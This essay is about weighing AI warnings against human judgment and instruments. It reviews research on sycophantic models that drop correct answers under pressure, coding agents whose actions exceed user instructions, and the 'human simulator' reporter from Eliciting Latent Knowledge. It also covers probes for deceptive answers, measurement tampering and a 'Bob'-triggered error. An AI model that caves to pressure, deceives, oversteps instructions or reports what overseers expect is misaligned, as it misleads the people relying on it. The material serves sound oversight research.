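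*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts after the language model was added, down from 25–30%. Patients received antibiotics no later than before. These results are consistent with the tool's higher accuracy, but acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy because people also accept wrong advice.

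### Wrong advice in fluent prose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed about 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

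Human approval was therefore weak evidence that the assistant was right, with a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.80, or about 1.2. A plant that treats an operator's agreement as confirmation of a language model's warning may be counting the same opinion twice.

Doctors trained in AI are vulnerable to bad advice too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice was sound. The study had no group without advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. In the one language-model trial that Taj and colleagues reviewed, which had 50 doctors, access to the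 model did not improve diagnostic reasoning.

A model's explanation often makes a wrong answer more convincing instead of helping people spot the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not make the answers more accurate.

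Stated confidence can work better if it matches the model's internal confidence. In the same study, people judged the model's answers more accurately when the researchers reworded its explanations to match in this way. But the benefit is not reliable. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested several ways of making 400 people more careful, including a warning and highlighting of uncertain passages. These reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, because they also discouraged people from following some good advice.

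Benk and Sokol also note that an AI system can change its user's beliefs and goals, and so change the standard by which the user judges it. For a compressor, the remedy is to ask the model for a prediction that the crew can check and that could prove wrong, such as "The outer bearing will be 10°C hotter than the inner one at full load." A statement like "The vibration pattern is consistent with progressive bearing degradation" adds nothing to the warning.

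The crew can also use the log to check the model's stated confidence. If only 30 of the last 100 warnings that the model gave at "90% confidence" were true, the crew should treat "90%" as roughly 30%.

### Asking again, or asking another model

An operator who doubts a language model's warning may ask the model again. The second answer will be worded differently, but it relies on the same training and data as the first, so it is not an independent second opinion.

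Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal errors that it makes inconsistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Widely scattered answers were a good sign that the model was making something up. The method does not catch errors that the model makes consistently, for example because it learned something false. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that as models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer but consistent ones did not. An operator therefore learns more from a changed answer than from an unchanged one, as with the compressor's repeated alarms.

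A model from a different company is more independent, but by less than an operator might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong guesses on a question with four options would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity must be due to wrong answers that would tempt anyone, but knowing that doesn't give an operator more independent evidence.

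Suppose the compressor has a 1% chance of a fault, and two models each give a warning in 90% of cases with a fault and 5% of cases without one. If both models warn and their errors are independent, the probability of a fault is 76.6%. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its warning has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90/0.50, and the probability is 25%. A vibration reading that none of the models used as input could then add much more information than warnings from three more models of the same sort.

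### Models that back down

An operator who sees normal gauges may tell the model it must be wrong. Language models often give in to such objections, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by asking models whether they were sure of correct answers they had given. Claude 1.3, an early model from the AI company Anthropic, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

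Later models gave way less often when challenged, but still did so in many cases. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three leading models of the time on mathematics and medical questions. The models moved towards the user's view in 58% of cases. The change corrected a wrong answer in about 44% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 15%. Backing down is therefore not always a fault. The rates will differ for newer models, so a plant has to measure them for the model it uses.

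A withdrawn warning should reassure the operator only if the model withdraws false warnings more readily than true ones. Suppose it withdraws 60% of false warnings and 50% of true ones after an objection. A withdrawal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 and lowers the probability that the compressor has a fault from 15.4% to 13.2%. The operator will probably feel much more reassured than this small drop justifies.

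Operators can mostly avoid swaying the model by giving it the new reading without their opinion of it, preferably in a fresh session. The log should keep both the original warning and the later answer. Otherwise, an investigator will see only that the model's answer matched the crew's view that nothing was wrong.

### Security alerts

Teams that defend computer networks face far more alerts than a compressor crew. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. If those figures are right and teams chose which alerts to examine at random, about 510 true alerts a day would go unexamined. This estimate is rough because teams do not choose at random, and Vectra AI,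 which sells alert-sorting software, has an interest in reporting large numbers.

Maundrill (2026), in *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*, reports another, more recent vendor survey, in which 26% of 168 security leaders named false positives and low-priority alerts as their biggest waste of time. Only 8% would trust AI to make security decisions without human approval. Analysts seem similarly cautious in how they use language models. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a working security centre, where analysts used the models to gather context and make sense of alerts, but made the final decisions themselves. The study recommended that models present evidence instead of recommendations.

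If an AI sorts the alerts first, a person can decide only about those that get through. Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines that shows a busy sailor fewer low-value alerts. It would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make the sailor review some of them. They have not yet tested whether it works, but any plant that lets a model filter its warnings needs to review a sample of the hidden ones, because otherwise nobody would find out which real faults the filter had hidden.

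### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, often ask a person for permission before a risky step. The request works as a warning, but usually nothing is wrong. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests.

That figure alone does not show that people approve by habit, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. To find out, a company would have to insert some harmful but contained requests and measure how often users approve them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%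 for new users. Some of them had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening, which may be better supervision than repeatedly clicking "yes".

Anthropic responded by having a second model screen the requests. In Anthropic's tests, this model missed 17% of a small set of real actions that exceeded the user's instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. A block is therefore strong evidence that an action goes beyond what the user asked for, with a likelihood ratio of about 200. A person who sees only the blocked requests has far fewer to read and more reason to read them, but will not see the overreaching actions that the model misses.

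### When the model may detect what the sensors cannot

So far the sensors and inspections have served as a check on the model. The hardest case is when the model is right and every instrument is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the screen looks normal. To predict the image correctly, the system may need to represent internally that the diamond has gone. If it does, it has "latent knowledge", information that its internal calculations contain but its output does not report. The owners want to train a second component, a reporter, to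 answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from those calculations.

They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- a direct translator, which reports what the system's internal calculations represent
- a human simulator, which works out what a person looking at the sensors would believe, and reports that.

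A reporter that translates the system's internal calculations and one that imitates a person give different answers only when the sensors mislead people, which is when the owners need the answer. More training examples of the same kind do not help, because both reporters get them all right. Penalising complicated reporters might not help either, since imitating a person could be simpler than translating the calculations of a very advanced system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu went through a series of possible training methods and for each one found a conceivable case in which it fails. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center paid $274,000 in prizes for other people's proposals, but did not consider the problem solved.

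A milder form of the problem affects ordinary assessors. Suppose engineers train the compressor's model on past inspections, which never find a certain type of crack, so the records list machines with that crack as sound. Training would then penalise the model for flagging the crack and reward it for predicting the inspector's verdict. A warning from such a model is a forecast that an inspection will find something, so a clean inspection of the same type directly contradicts it. If the engineers had trained the model on breakdowns and strip-downs instead, a clean inspection would be much weaker evidence against the warning. The sepsis models have the same limitation, because they learn from cases that clinicians recognised.

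### Progress since 2021

Later research has tried to read the information directly from a model's internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in that activity that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation, as truth does. Their method used no labelled answers and was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own stated answers. But many patterns other than truth also pass that test, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that the method could instead pick up whatever feature was most prominent, such as the opinion of a character in the text.

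In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, on questions without Bob. When Bob was present and the model's answers were wrong, the probe recovered 89% of the lost ability to tell true from false, and 75% on questions harder than its training examples. The model still contained the correct information, and the researchers could extract it without relying on the model's answers.

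Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied the problem closest to the operator's in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four sets of text examples in which several measurements all indicate a good outcome, either because it happened or because something tampered with the measurements. Their methods used a model's internal activity to distinguish the two cases, and did so better than simple alternatives on most sets, but were far from perfect.

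*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained to detect deceptive answers from a large language model. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in the tests. If those error rates hold in real use, a flag has a likelihood ratio of nearly 100. The researchers in all of these experiments could score their methods because they knew the right answers, but operators cannot check a warning about a fault that no instrument can show until the machine fails or someone takes it apart.

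### Evidence for believing the model over the instruments

To decide whether to believe a model when every instrument reads normal, the crew needs the model's record in such disagreements. A good overall record is not enough, because most of it comes from cases where the model and the instruments agreed, or where a gauge could show whether the model was right. The crew can get the record it needs by stripping down a random sample of machines that had both a warning and normal readings. If 12 of 40 such machines are faulty, the true share is probably between about 17% and 47%. If the threshold for stopping a compressor is a 10% chance of a fault, that would justify a stop even with every gauge normal.

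Such a record takes a long time to build. Engineers can get evidence faster by creating faults that the sensors miss, for example by fitting a slightly cracked bearing to a test machine. Suppose the model gives warnings for 70% of these hidden faults and for 5% of sound machines with clean readings, a likelihood ratio of 14. Only about 0.2% of compressors with clean readings have a fault, since faults are rare and the sensors catch 80% of them. A warning raises the probability of a fault to about 2.9%, which is enough to justify a £5,000 examination by a method that can find cracks, but not a £100,000 stop.

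Operators should also know what data the model could have based its warning on. If it uses a vibration signal that the gauges do not show, it could detect a crack that they would miss. Engineers can test whether the warning depends on that signal by replacing it with one from a healthy machine. If the warning persists, it is based on something else. If the model has only the same readings as the operators, it may still detect a pattern that people overlook, but its record on hidden faults is then the only reason to trust the warning.

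After a software update or a move to a new plant, the crew should treat the model's warnings as a reason to check the machine until there is a new record of how accurate those warnings are. A plant that cannot afford to take apart sound machines or create test faults will never have evidence that its model can detect faults the instruments miss, no matter how long the model runs or how good its explanations are.
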